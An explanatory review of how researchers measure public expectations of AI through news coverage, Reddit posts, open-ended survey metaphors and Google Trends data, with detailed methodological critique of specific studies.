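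When researchers used just 100 human labels and no model, they found false differences only about 10% of the time, compared with 30–40% when they added a model's labels without correcting them. However, researchers miss many real differences with so small a sample. Statistical corrections bring false positives down to the accepted level, but they can also raise the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points.

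### Thirty years of *The New York Times*

The founding study of AI coverage, *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017), predates these models. Fast and Horvitz, both computer scientists, collected all of the more than 3 million articles that *The New York Times* published between January 1986 and the middle of 2016. They kept the just over 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". They chose paragraphs because a single sentence often lacks context, and a reader labelling a whole article can overlook the one relevant passage.

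Three paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk read each paragraph. They used five-point scales to rate how relevant it was to AI and how optimistic or pessimistic it was about AI's future. They also had a fixed list of hopes and concerns, such as better health care, lost jobs or humans losing control of AI, and ticked any they found in the paragraph. Workers agreed 97% of the time on whether a paragraph had anything to do with AI, but only 70% on whether it was optimistic or pessimistic.

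Fast and Horvitz then had to decide how many of the three workers must tick a concern before it counted. They tested the options on military uses of AI by reading for themselves every paragraph that at least one worker had ticked:

| Votes required | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.18 |

The researchers required only one vote, because requiring two would have lost about 40% of the genuine cases. Recall for one vote is perfect by construction, since they did not look for concerns that all three workers had missed. A precision of 0.81 means that about a fifth of the ticks were wrong. Over the thirty years, the workers found only 231 mentions of losing control of AI. If their error rate was the same as for military uses, about 44 of those were false.

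Coverage fell after 1987, when funding and enthusiasm for AI collapsed, and reached its lowest point in 1995. It rose steeply from late 2009. The subjects mentioned alongside AI also changed, from space weapons in the 1980s to chess in the 1990s and driverless vehicles after 2010. Throughout the period, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by roughly two or three to one.

Even so, some worries became more common. The share of AI articles that mentioned losing control of AI more than tripled from the 1980s. Fears about work increased sharply in the last years of the study, while hopeful remarks about it became rarer. Hopes for health care and education grew. Complaints that AI was progressing too slowly peaked in 1988. These trends are compatible with the optimistic tone, because an article can welcome a new medical tool and still quote someone who fears for radiologists' jobs.

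The tripling is based on few articles, with fewer than eight mentions a year on average, so the figure for any single year is unreliable. But the workers labelled old and new paragraphs for the same study, so the rise can't come from coders becoming stricter or more lenient over the decades. Labelling errors alone could produce a tripling only if the error rate differed greatly between old and new articles.

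Fast and Horvitz treat the newspaper as a proxy for public opinion. Their one check was to train a classifier on the workers' labels and apply it to every post on the discussion site Reddit that mentioned artificial intelligence between 2010 and 2015. Talk of losing control of AI followed a similar trend on Reddit and in the newspaper. This doesn't show that the newspaper influenced Reddit's users, or that either group of writers represented people who wrote nothing. Both groups may have been reacting to the same films, product launches and warnings from famous scientists.

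### Coverage after ChatGPT

Ryazanov and colleagues compared the six months before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 with the six months after it. The 18 sites they studied went from an average of 132 AI articles a month to 842, just over a sixfold increase, although they describe it as tenfold in the paper's abstract.

To measure the sense of danger, they used software that recognises semantic frames, which are narrower than the frames discussed so far. A semantic frame is a standard situation that a word brings to mind. For example, "warn" brings to mind a speaker and something to be warned about. The share of articles with at least one danger-related semantic frame in a sentence about AI rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

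This rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because the average number of AI mentions per article also rose, from 8.8 to 11.8. Each extra mention gives a word like "risk" another chance to appear nearby. If every mention had the same 5.2% chance of coming with such a word, and every article had the average number of mentions, the extra mentions alone would have raised the share from 37.7% to 47%. This is a rough calculation, because real articles vary a good deal.

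Two other results avoid the problem. Danger-related frames grew from 1.76% to 2.19% of semantic frames in sentences about AI, a relative increase of about a quarter. Two people also read 400 sentences that contained such a frame, half from before ChatGPT and half from after. One reader judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones. The other reader's figures were 31% and 67.5%. Much of the increase came from sentences about specific abuses such as fraud, but vague references to AI's dangers also roughly doubled.

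Some of the change may reflect which outlets were covering AI. Only about 1% of the collection's Fox News articles come from the first six months, so Fox had almost no influence on the "before" figures but a good deal on the "after" ones. Comparing each outlet with its own earlier coverage would remove this effect.

Even a perfect measure of danger in news articles may reveal little about expectations if the articles are mostly about the present. A newspaper can report this year's deepfake scandals at length, for example, without making any forecast. *Disappointment or hype?*, a study of three leading American dailies, found a cautious tone and more emphasis on everyday uses and current effects than on speculative futures.

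### Differences between countries and political leanings

Ittefaq and colleagues (2025) made an early large comparison between countries. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, they used a topic model on 38,787 newspaper articles from 12 countries, published between 2010 and 2023, and found nine frames, most commonly business and economic impact. Piper and Pearman cite the study as showing that North American coverage was more negative than coverage elsewhere. However, the study used 12 newspapers for 12 countries, so a difference between countries may only reflect a difference between two newspapers.

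Allaham and colleagues used many more outlets for their six-country study, which covers articles from January 2022 to October 2024. They could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles they had identified, partly because of paywalls, so their collection represents free news better than subscription newspapers. They used GPT-4o to summarise every harm that an article attributed to AI and to sort the harms into categories. Among articles that mentioned any harm, 44.6% in South Africa covered social, economic or environmental harms, compared with 37.3% in the United States and 25.1% in Israel. Malicious use of AI, such as cyberattacks and disinformation, was most prominent in Australia, at 38.6%, and least prominent in the United States, at 31.1%.

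These percentages show which harms the press in each country writes about most, but not which country's press is the most worried, because the total leaves out articles that mention no harm.

Within the United States, the researchers compared outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check:

| Harm covered | Left-leaning outlets | Right-leaning outlets |
|---|---|---|
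| Social, economic or environmental harm | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Malicious use | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

The table's figures for discrimination are misleading on their own. Right-leaning outlets wrote about it more, but often meant bias against conservatives, for example in ChatGPT's answers or in an image generator's portrayal of America's founders. Left-leaning outlets wrote about police wrongly arresting a pregnant woman after a facial recognition match, and about mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour. Readers of both kinds of outlet could come to expect AI to be biased, but against different people.

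The choice of categories also affects which fears appear in the results. Allaham and colleagues' study of 27 countries had a category for existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or its control over AI, and found it in 7.2% of articles that mentioned a harm. Societal risks, such as job losses and political manipulation, appeared in 50.6%. The six-country study has no separate category for existential risk. It groups dangerous capabilities with ordinary technical failures, and 20.0% of the American articles fell into that combined category, so treating this figure as a measure of existential fear would greatly overestimate it. The 7.2% is also uncertain, because it comes from the scheme on which GPT-4o scored 0.60, and false positives distort estimates of rare categories the most.

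### A baseline for AI coverage

Gloomy coverage of AI in American newspapers may reflect worry about AI, or it may reflect a gloomy tone in all their coverage. Piper and Pearman's study, from October 2026, is valuable because it tries to separate these explanations. They collected 8,924 articles about AI, published from January 2022 to September 2024 by 12 outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. For comparison, they added 4,000 articles, 1,000 from each region, drawn at random from those their filter had rejected.

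Piper and Pearman used two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to analyse every article. Each model summarised the article's moral in one sentence, reduced it to a few keywords, and labelled the article positive, neutral or negative. Because the wording of the instructions can affect the answers, Piper and Pearman wrote eight versions and picked one at random for each article. In a check of 100 articles, human readers judged 96% of GPT-4o's keywords and 82% of Gemini's to be at least moderately relevant.

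North American stories about AI stood out for morals about scepticism, risk, exploitation and greed, and had fewer about development, prosperity and cooperation. They were also much more often negative than AI stories from other regions. But the same newspapers' other stories were more negative still:

| Share of stories labelled negative | North America | Other three regions |
|---|---|---|
| About AI | 33.1% | 12.8–14.7% |
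| Comparison stories | 40.8% | 14.9–24.5% |

In every region, then, AI had a slightly better press than the comparison stories did. In North America the difference was 7.7 points.

Piper and Pearman also asked how much of the caution in North American AI stories could be explained by their negativity. Before adjusting for sentiment, they found that these stories were 15.1 points more likely than those from other regions to have a cautionary keyword, such as "risk", "privacy" or "responsibility". The gap fell to 5.0 points after the adjustment, which in effect compared stories with similar sentiment. It stayed between 3.9 and 6.3 points when they left out each newspaper in turn. They conclude that a general habit of negative reporting accounts for much of North America's caution about AI, though not all of it.

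The adjustment is weaker evidence for that conclusion than the table is. The instructions for labelling sentiment were to judge whether the story represented *AI* positively or negatively, not whether its overall tone was negative. A story that portrays AI badly usually has a cautionary moral, so adjusting for the portrayal removes part of the concern about AI that the study was meant to isolate. The gap could have shrunk to 5.0 points even if American journalists covered every subject except AI positively.

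The comparison stories are evidence against that possibility, but the wording affects them too. The models were asked how AI came across in articles that were not about AI. Their answers presumably reflect the general tone instead, in which case the two rows of the table measure slightly different things. Asking about each story's tone without mentioning AI would give a cleaner test.

The results also support the warnings of Baumann and colleagues. The odds that GPT-4o gave a story a cautionary keyword were about half the odds for Gemini, and the odds for a story from India were about half those for one from North America. The choice of model therefore affected the labels about as much as the story's region did. The regional comparison still holds because both models labelled every story and the gap appeared with each. Using one model for the North American articles and another for the Indian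 ones could have created or erased the gap.

A measure of AI coverage needs a baseline of other coverage. Suppose the negative share of a newspaper's AI stories rises from 30% to 40% over three years. If the negative share of its business, health and sport stories rose by 10 percentage points over the same period, the change is not specific to AI. Fast and Horvitz used such a baseline for the amount of coverage, dividing the number of AI articles by the total number the newspaper published that year, but not for its tone.

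### Whether coverage changes expectations

News coverage could change public opinion by giving people beliefs they would not otherwise have. It could also follow public opinion, if editors print what worried readers want to read. Or journalists and the public could respond separately to the same events. All three explanations are consistent with what happened in the months after ChatGPT's release, when news sites published six times as many articles about AI and associated it more closely with danger, while Pew recorded a jump in public concern.

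Comparing a daily series on the tone of news coverage with Jones's survey could show whether the tone turned before, after or at the same time as support for AI did in spring 2025. Even if the news clearly turned first, that would not prove it influenced opinion, because journalists often learn of an event before the public feels its effects.

There is some evidence that press coverage of AI differs from public opinion. *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious*, published by Middle East AI News, reports on a study of 12,000 articles from 2025. The study found that 57% of coverage was positive and that coverage overstated the public's excitement in most of the 19 markets surveyed. Chief executives were the most visible commentators and the most consistently positive. The study comes from Carma, a company that sells media analysis, so it deserves less weight than the academic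 work.

Experiments can establish influence directly, because the researcher decides who reads what. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants from the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ only in content.

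Participants then rated how likely it was that AI would cause, or be capable of causing, various outcomes. Headlines about existential risk raised the ratings for existential outcomes by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in one experiment and by 0.25 in another, equivalent to about a quarter of participants moving up one point. The question is an imperfect measure of expectations because it mixes what AI will do with what it could do.

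Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from immediate harms, as some critics claim. They found no consistent evidence that it does. In one experiment, participants who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms somewhat lower, but this result did not recur in the larger experiment that followed. Participants in every group thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

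Reading a longer text can change some views about AI but not others. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, questioned 815 Americans before and after they read several pages about AI. Most read neutral explanations, and it made little or no difference whether these described AI in human terms, such as by saying it "thinks". The 97 participants who read excerpts about catastrophic risks afterwards had a lower opinion of AI's impact on society and less confidence in safety testing.

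Participants' views about AI replacing human workers barely moved. These questions covered some expectations, such as whether AI will be at least as good as human doctors at managing treatment in 10 to 20 years. The result on whether humans might lose control of AI was inconclusive. The reading thus changed an attitude more clearly than it changed any forecast, though excerpts about catastrophe may not be the best test of beliefs about jobs. Hou and colleagues only compared this group's answers before and after the reading, so some participants may have changed theirs because they guessed what the researchers wanted.

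Both studies took their measurements within minutes of the reading. Someone who reads one alarming article among dozens of others over several years may forget it or come to discount it. Constant repetition may also leave readers with a message that no single article could have given them. Outside an experiment, people also choose their own news, so those who read the most alarming coverage may have been alarmed already.

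A panel study that recorded what people read could deal with the last difficulty. Researchers would first ask participants for forecasts, such as the chance that AI will halve the number of bookkeepers by 2040. They would track the AI coverage each person saw and ask for the forecasts again months later. They could then compare people who started with the same forecast but read different news.

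## Online posts and answers in people's own words

A survey can measure only the expectations its designers thought to ask about. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) describes how ChatGPT users reacted in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced the model GPT-4o with GPT-5. Some complained of broken work routines, and others felt they had lost a friend. Probably no pollster had a question ready about these reactions, but users were soon writing about them on Reddit.

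Online posts show which hopes and fears people raise without being asked, and, like news articles, they can be dated to the day. But researchers don't choose who posts, so the posts may not represent the wider public.

### Who posts and who stays silent

Most people with an opinion about AI probably never publish it, and some of those who do post far more than others. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) compares Reddit with Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. In its data, the most active 1% of Reddit authors wrote 13.5% of the content, while about 63% of users posted or commented exactly once. Counting each author once would reduce the influence of heavy posters, but it would still leave out people who never post.

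Online posts misrepresent opinion most when satisfied people post less often than dissatisfied ones. Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 users, 7,000 satisfied and 3,000 dissatisfied. In a typical month, 1% of the satisfied users and 4% of the dissatisfied users post about it. That makes 70 positive posts and 120 negative ones, so 63% of the posts are negative although only 30% of the users are dissatisfied. If an outage then doubles the rate at which dissatisfied users post, the negative share rises to 77% even though no one has changed their mind.

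Software writes some posts, and these may be more common in discussions of AI than in most others. *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024) suggests that machine-written text is more common in posts about technology, perhaps because people who write about technology know the tools better. On the blogging site Medium, posts that it classed as AI-generated received an average of 4.2 comments, compared with 7.4 for the others. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026), however, compared posts by the same author and found that those with more signs of AI writing drew more reactions and comments. The people who relied on AI most also posted more often, so their posts could take up a growing share of any collection, particularly one that favours popular posts.

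### Reddit before and after model releases

Rahimzadeh and colleagues studied how people's views of a chatbot changed when its maker released a new model. They collected 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit communities about AI products, written between October 2022 and December 2025. Two communities about OpenAI and ChatGPT accounted for 68% of the posts.

A language model identified which AI models each post mentioned, and about 363,000 posts mentioned at least one. It then labelled each post about a single AI model as positive, neutral or negative towards that model. Its labels matched those of human readers fairly well on 150 test posts, although the readers disagreed with about a third of its "positive" labels.

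The researchers had the language model identify the subjects of the posts instead of starting from a fixed list. They divided the posts into 365 batches, and the model summarised each batch and grouped the summaries into concepts, such as "Pricing & Limits". A question defined each concept. Merging duplicates reduced the number of concepts from 4,979 to 236.

They compared posts from equal periods before and after each release. The period was 46 days on each side for OpenAI, 55 for Anthropic and as many as 131 for Elon Musk's xAI, depending on how close together each company's releases were. The table gives changes in percentage points.

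| Release | Positive posts | Negative posts | What people wrote about more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | −1.8 | +1.6 | Features that OpenAI had shown but not yet supplied |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | −3.5 | +10.3 | Loss of older models, worse performance |
| GPT-5.1 (OpenAI) | +3.1 | −4.3 | Technical faults, refusals to answer |
| Claude 4 (Anthropic) | +5.3 | −10.5 | Coding and automation |
| Claude 4.1 (Anthropic) | −0.5 | +6.4 | Declining performance |
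| Grok 3 (xAI) | +4.2 | +8.0 | Missing features, unreliable answers |
| R1 (DeepSeek) | −8.1 | +16.0 | Missing features, comparisons with rival models |

Seventeen of the 35 releases in the study coincided with a statistically significant shift in sentiment, when chance alone would produce about two. GPT-4o is the only release in the table without a significant shift.

Over the whole period, the negative share of posts about OpenAI's models rose from 27% to 46%, mostly because the neutral share fell. For posts about Anthropic's models, the positive share rose from roughly 20% to 35% between late 2023 and late 2025, and the negative share fell from 49% to 27%. Posts in Anthropic's own communities were more negative about its models (36.7%) than posts elsewhere on Reddit (28.7%), so loyal fans in those communities do not explain the improvement.

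The reaction to GPT-4o comes closest of these to showing an expectation in the strict sense. OpenAI had demonstrated a model that could hold a spoken conversation and see through a phone's camera, but many users then found that they could not yet do either. The share of posts about a gap between what users expected and what they got rose by 19.4 points, the largest rise for any concept in the study. These users' expectations were about what one product would do within days or weeks, and their posts do not show whether they expected AI to take their jobs by 2040.

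### How much a release explains

Rahimzadeh and colleagues mostly write that releases "correlated" with changes in sentiment, but they also conclude that releases reshape it. The evidence for this conclusion is stronger for some releases than for others.

The comparison of posts before and after the change is persuasive for GPT-5. There were thousands of posts in each period, and many of the complaints were about the change itself. When people say they are angry because a company took away the model they used, a researcher does not have to infer the cause from timing alone.

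Claude 4.1 is a weaker case because the reactions counted for it include complaints about a temporary fault and new usage limits. Anthropic acknowledged that the fault made the model perform worse for a few days at the end of August 2025, and it introduced the weekly limits about three weeks after the release. The 2,695 posts from this period also serve as the "before" period for the next release, Claude 4.5. The same complaints therefore contribute to both the 6.4-point rise in negative posts after Claude 4.1 and the 7.7-point fall after Claude 4.5. Some of Claude 4.5's apparent success probably reflects the end of those troubles.

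The study has 119 posts from the 25 days before DeepSeek released R1 and 2,253 from the 25 days after. Most of the later posts probably came from people who had never written about DeepSeek before, and many of them got error messages because demand had overwhelmed the service. The 16-point rise in negative posts is therefore a difference between a few early enthusiasts and many newcomers. Tracking the same people's posts from before to after the release would show whether anyone had changed their mind.

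The sentiment results would be stronger if the researchers checked whether posts about competing models also became more negative in the same weeks. A similar shift would point to a cause other than the release. They could also account for people who post repeatedly. Their tests treat every post as independent, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are.

The changes in subject matter need more caution because Rahimzadeh and colleagues, to save computing time, checked each post only against the concepts from its own batch. A post about prices could therefore go without the "Pricing & Limits" label if that concept had not been identified in its batch.

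This may have affected the result for "Diverse Use Cases", a concept that covers any post describing a specific task for which someone uses ChatGPT. It applied to fewer than five of the 2,264 posts from before GPT-4o's release, but to more than 9% of the 3,879 posts from after it. People had surely described such tasks before May 2024. If the batches roughly followed date order, the jump could simply mean that later batches produced the concept. The 19.4-point rise in disappointed expectations may partly reflect the same error, though the posts that the researchers read and paraphrased support their account of the rise.

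### Three debates about AI

Anthis and colleagues looked for the ideas people use to make sense of AI as a whole. The newspaper articles they collected often mention AI only in passing, so they kept just the text within two sentences of a search term, an average of 84 words per article. On Twitter, they concentrated on verified accounts, which kept out many automated accounts but also most ordinary users. A model built from unverified accounts gave similar but noisier results.

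Their topic model represents each word as a long list of numbers, with similar lists for words that people use in similar contexts. An algorithm then groups related words, and the researchers name each group. They called one group from Twitter "Existential Risk" because its closest terms included "destroy", "singularity" and "wipe out". Newspapers wrote relatively more about the components of AI systems, such as smart home devices, while Twitter users wrote relatively more about social issues, such as European law.

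Anthis and colleagues held 57 interviews with AI professionals about these subjects, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, using topics from early versions of the model as prompts. They identified three debates from the interviews and texts combined, which they call method, mind and morality.

The debate about method concerns whether experts write rules for an AI system to follow or the system learns from large amounts of data. Several interviewees thought developers would inevitably keep building larger systems that learn from data. Others objected that such systems learn correlations instead of causes. One of them, a manager called Diana in the study, pointed out that many predictive models had failed during the COVID-19 pandemic because their assumptions no longer held.

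In the debate about mind, people disagree over whether AI is a tool or something more like a coworker. One interviewee dismissed talk of AI coworkers as a "marketing ploy", while another thought a chatbot deserved the status of "an early proto-entity". Some thought people would inevitably treat AI as human. One interviewee had decided to have humanlike conversations only with humans.

The moral debate is about whether to slow AI development down or speed it up. Interviewees who discussed moral questions tended to stress either the benefits or the risks, not both. Some who favoured faster development thought ethics was already settled or was not a developer's concern.

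All three debates involve expectations, though not as their main subject. The debate over whether larger systems will keep improving is about the future, but the one over whether a chatbot is a tool is about what it is now, and the one over whether to slow down is about what people should do.

The interviews do not represent the public, and Anthis and colleagues do not claim they do. The first author searched LinkedIn for online events about AI in July 2021 and invited attendees whose profiles mentioned the subject. The participants spoke English and had worked in AI for an average of nine years; 77% were male, and half lived in the United States. They were probably more senior and better connected than most people in their field, let alone outside it. A bookkeeper might have no view on how developers build AI and care most about something none of the three debates covers, such as whether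 she will be free to refuse to use it.

The interviews also cannot reliably show how professionals' views changed after ChatGPT. Only 13 people took part in both years, so a difference between 2021 and 2023 could come from the 17 who did not return and the 14 who joined.

### One subject on five channels

Where people publish also affects what they say. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI as We Describe It*, compared how five channels presented the use of language models in health between December 2022 and December 2024. They searched for items that mentioned both subjects, removed irrelevant ones and kept 21,773 news articles, research press releases, YouTube videos, TikTok videos and Reddit posts.

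The uses of AI mentioned varied by channel. About 31% of the Reddit posts and 27% of the TikTok videos mentioned AI as a form of therapy or mental health support, and more than a fifth of each mentioned it as an emotional companion. News articles and press releases focused on clinical uses, especially diagnosis, although the news articles also covered therapy to some extent. Someone who studied only newspapers would underestimate how much people were posting about chatbots as counsellors.

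The tone was generally positive and became more so over the two years. It was most positive on TikTok and YouTube and roughly neutral in the news, while Reddit had the widest range. This result and the finding that posts in Reddit's AI communities were more often negative than positive can both be true because the studies measured different things. Zhou and colleagues measured the emotional tone of the words in posts about health, whereas Rahimzadeh and colleagues judged whether an author was for or against a particular product.

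Risks appeared much less often on TikTok and Reddit than in news articles and on YouTube. The most common kind on every channel was risk to the quality or production of information, which 79% of news articles and 76% of YouTube videos mentioned. Risks to human relationships in care appeared in 3.3% of TikTok videos and 6.2% of Reddit posts. On YouTube, 31% of videos explained that language models generate new text instead of looking up answers, but almost nobody explained this on the other channels.

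Some of this contrast comes from differences in length. The median YouTube transcript had 3,228 words and the median news article 898, compared with 297 for a Reddit post and 228 for a TikTok video. A longer text has more room for a warning, so its author may be no more worried than the author of a shorter one. Comparing passages of equal length would be fairer.

### Metaphors from a defined sample

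Researchers can also choose whom to ask and let them answer in their own words. AI companies do this with their own users, but that leaves out people who avoid the product. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked an open question of a sample that matched the American population in gender, age, ethnicity and education.

The researchers recruited 12,933 people through Prolific between May 2023 and August 2024, roughly 1,000 a month, with four months missing because of technical problems. Participants read the question "What is the best metaphor for how AI works?" and completed the sentence "AI is like … because …". The researchers blocked copying and pasting and removed 276 answers that closely resembled ChatGPT's. They ended up with 11,790 usable metaphors and sorted most of them into 20 groups.

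The most common metaphors were a tool and a brain, at 10% each, followed by a search engine at 9% and an assistant and a robot at 8% each. 57 people, or 0.5%, called AI a thief. About 5% described it as a force that would shape the future. One of them compared it to the arrival of smartphones and thought it would make everyone lazier. Cheng and colleagues asked how AI works, and most people answered that question, so the 5% figure does not show that few Americans had expectations about AI.

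Over the period, people became more likely to compare AI to a teacher, a friend or an assistant, and less likely to compare it to a computer or a search engine. The share of metaphors describing AI as humanlike rose by 34%. Average warmth, meaning how friendly and trustworthy AI seemed, rose by 41%, while average competence fell by 8%.

The size of the rise in warmth is hard to interpret. Software scored each metaphor from −1 to 1 by comparing it with lists of warm and cold words, and if the average starts near zero, a small change can be a large percentage. The scores for single answers are also unreliable. For example, the software scored "It grinds my gears" and "Shoddy thief" as warm. Still, the growing number of metaphors describing AI as a friend or teacher supports the same trend without depending on the scores.

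People's metaphors for AI are also somewhat related to how much they trust it. Demographic traits and frequency of AI use together explained 12% of the variation in trust, and adding the metaphors and their scores raised this to 21%. But the sample came from an opt-in panel, so it was not random.

### Warmer metaphors and angrier posts

Reddit posts about OpenAI's models became steadily more negative, and less often positive, between the releases of GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4o in May 2024. Over much of the same period, the metaphors that Cheng and colleagues collected became warmer. Pew found almost no change in Americans' concern about AI between the summers of 2023 and 2024.

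This is partly because of who was speaking. Someone who posts in a ChatGPT community probably uses the product often enough to notice when it refuses a request or gives a worse answer than it did last month. People who get what they want have less reason to post. The metaphor study paid everyone for an answer, including people who had hardly used a chatbot and had nothing to complain about.

The sources also measured different things. The Reddit labels record a person's stance towards one company's product, the metaphors record what people think AI in general resembles, and Pew asks people to weigh excitement against concern. The same person could call AI an assistant in a survey and complain on Reddit that the product had become lazy. The metaphors also implied less competence over time, which fits the complaints on Reddit, so these two sources may differ more on how friendly AI seems than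 on how well it works.

A survey could separate these explanations by asking respondents whether they had ever posted about AI. If those who had posted were much more negative than the rest, selection would account for much of the disagreement. If they gave the same answers as everyone else, the disagreement would have to come mainly from what researchers asked and how they labelled the posts.

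## Search data as a measure of attention

People who never post about AI may still look it up, since a search takes a few seconds and has no audience. Search data therefore include many of the people missing from studies of Reddit. Google Trends, a free tool that shows how popular a search is on Google, has data going back to 2004, long before most surveys about AI began.

### How Google calculates a score

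Google Trends does not show the number of searches. Google divides the searches for a term by all searches in the same place and period, then rescales the results so that the highest is 100:

score = 100 × (share of searches in this period ÷ highest share in any period)

A search can therefore become more common while its score falls, as in this invented example:

| Month | All searches | Searches for "AI jobs" | Share | Score |
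|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1,000 million | 2.0 million | 0.20% | 100 |
| June | 1,500 million | 2.4 million | 0.16% | 80 |

Searches for "AI jobs" rose by 20% in June, but searches of all kinds rose by 50%, so AI jobs made up a smaller share of all searches.

Every score also depends on the peak. If a news story pushed the share to 2% in December, January's score would drop from 100 to 10 and June's from 80 to 8. Google rounds scores to whole numbers, so if the term were compared with one a hundred times as popular, both months would score 1.

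To protect privacy, Google shows a score of 0 whenever the number of searches falls below a threshold it keeps secret, so a 0 does not mean that nobody searched. Google also adds small random fluctuations, which can look like spikes in the series for a rare term.

Google calculates the scores from a sample of searches and draws a new sample each day, so two downloads of the same series can differ. Moon and Barlev (2026), in a guide to the tool for psychologists, tested this by downloading the same series on six days. Reliability averaged 0.95 for series without zeros, where 1 means perfect agreement. It averaged 0.73 for series with up to 10% zeros, and 0.06 for those with more than half. Searches for "AI" are probably common enough to avoid this problem in most countries, but searches for a specific question about AI in one small American state may not be.

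Google Trends users can choose between a term and a topic. A term matches the words people typed, while a topic groups searches about one concept, including misspellings and translations. Google recommends topics, and they are useful for AI because the abbreviation has other meanings. *Google Trends Data*, which explains the OECD's charts of AI searches, reports that the OECD used topics but still had to remove false matches such as the drawing program Adobe Illustrator.

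Google does not publish which searches each topic includes. Moon and Barlev found that the "Weather" topic apparently left out the Spanish words for weather, so most Spanish-speaking countries seemed to have no interest in the weather. In *The (mis)use of Google Trends data in the social sciences*, Hölzl, Keusch and Sajons found a topic that sometimes scored lower than a single term it was supposed to include, which should be impossible.

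### What people have searched for since ChatGPT

A score has no unit, so *How popular is ChatGPT?* (Stewart, 2023) compared searches about AI with searches for familiar things. From ChatGPT's release to late February 2023, Americans searched for it more than for Taylor Swift, but only about a third as often as for the word game Wordle. They had usually searched for OpenAI less than for the defunct chain Blockbuster Video, but their searches for OpenAI rose about fifteenfold and reached the level of those for Samsung.

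For most of the previous decade, people around the world had searched for AI about as often as for dinosaurs. Searches about AI then roughly tripled in less than a year, reaching the level of searches about birds. Searches about AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, had roughly quadrupled in two years but were still about as rare as searches about colonising the moon. Stewart could not tell whether ChatGPT's release had affected searches about alignment.

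Searches for "ChatGPT" overstate curiosity about it, because many people type the name just to open the website. They also show little about what people expect from AI in the future. In the first months after ChatGPT's release, attention to AI products grew much more visibly than attention to AI's long-term risks.

More recent data from Google show growth in 2025 in searches that begin with "can AI" or combine "how to" with "AI", such as "can ai create a video for me". Most people making these searches presumably wanted help with an immediate task. The OECD's charts, which start in 2010, set each country's peak to 100, so a score of 60 in Japan and 40 in Canada would not mean that people in Japan were more interested.

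### Searches that come close to an expectation

A search for "Will AI take my job" is closer to an expectation than a search for "ChatGPT", because it mentions an outcome and the person it would affect. But it is a question, and the search score does not show what answer the person expects.

People who are already sure of the answer also have little reason to search for it, so such searches may be most common while people are undecided. A later decline could mean that most people had stopped worrying, or that most now took the loss for granted.

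Moon and Barlev advise researchers to consider what someone in a given situation would want to find out. A bookkeeper who expected AI to replace her might look for training courses or for "jobs AI can't do". These searches suggest a belief more strongly than the question does, though she might be searching on behalf of her son.

Researchers can check what searches reflect by comparing them with surveys. Moon and Barlev cite a British study in which searches related to boredom correlated at 0.85 with the boredom people reported to YouGov. A similar study could compare searches about AI and jobs with answers to YouGov's recurring question on automation. But that question is about whether people are worried, so a close match would show only that the searches track worry.

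Searches that track public interest in a topic may also stop tracking it. On 5 June 2023, British searches related to boredom jumped because "ennui" was the answer to that day's Wordle.

### An index of 20 search terms

Combining many terms makes an index less sensitive to accidents like this. *Coupled-NeuralHP* (Rafe and Das, May 2026) combined monthly American searches for 20 terms from January 2014 to December 2023. The terms include "machine learning", "self-driving car", "deepfake", "AI regulation" and "ChatGPT", and none of the 20 concerns a particular future outcome.

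Rafe and Das put the 20 series on a common scale and applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the series that captures the most variance. This sum, called the first component, captured 58.8% of the variance, and they used it as their index of public attention to AI. The high percentage means that many of the series moved together, but that may be simply because most of them grew over the decade.

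The index is also poorly suited to the period after ChatGPT. Rafe and Das set the weights using data up to December 2022, when ChatGPT had been public for only a month, so that they could test their forecasts on 2023. The index leaves out a second component, which accounts for 13.1% of the variance and reflects the later surge in searches about generative AI and its governance.

To check the index, Rafe and Das compared it with the share of Americans who told Pew that they had heard a lot about AI. The correlation was 0.57, but it is based on only three points in time. Two unrelated series of three random values would correlate at least this strongly, positively or negatively, about 61% of the time. With only three points, a correlation has to exceed 0.997 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

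Even slight agreement can produce such a figure. If the index went from low to middle to high in equal steps, while the survey went from low to high to middle, the correlation would be 0.5. Rafe and Das acknowledge that three points provide limited validation. Even a perfect match would support the index only as a measure of attention.

The study mainly examined whether innovation in AI precedes the public's response. It measured innovation by counting American patent publications in eight areas of AI, not product releases. Patent offices often publish applications more than a year after filing, and few members of the public read them. The study therefore cannot show whether people respond to new AI products.

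Its evidence about patents is also weak. The version of the model that Rafe and Das selected has links from patents to searches but none from searches to patents, and they report that this pattern stayed the same when they varied the data or the random starting point. Their settings largely explain why. They had switched off the links from searches to patents in this version and allowed at most half of the eight possible links in the other direction, and the model used exactly half every time.

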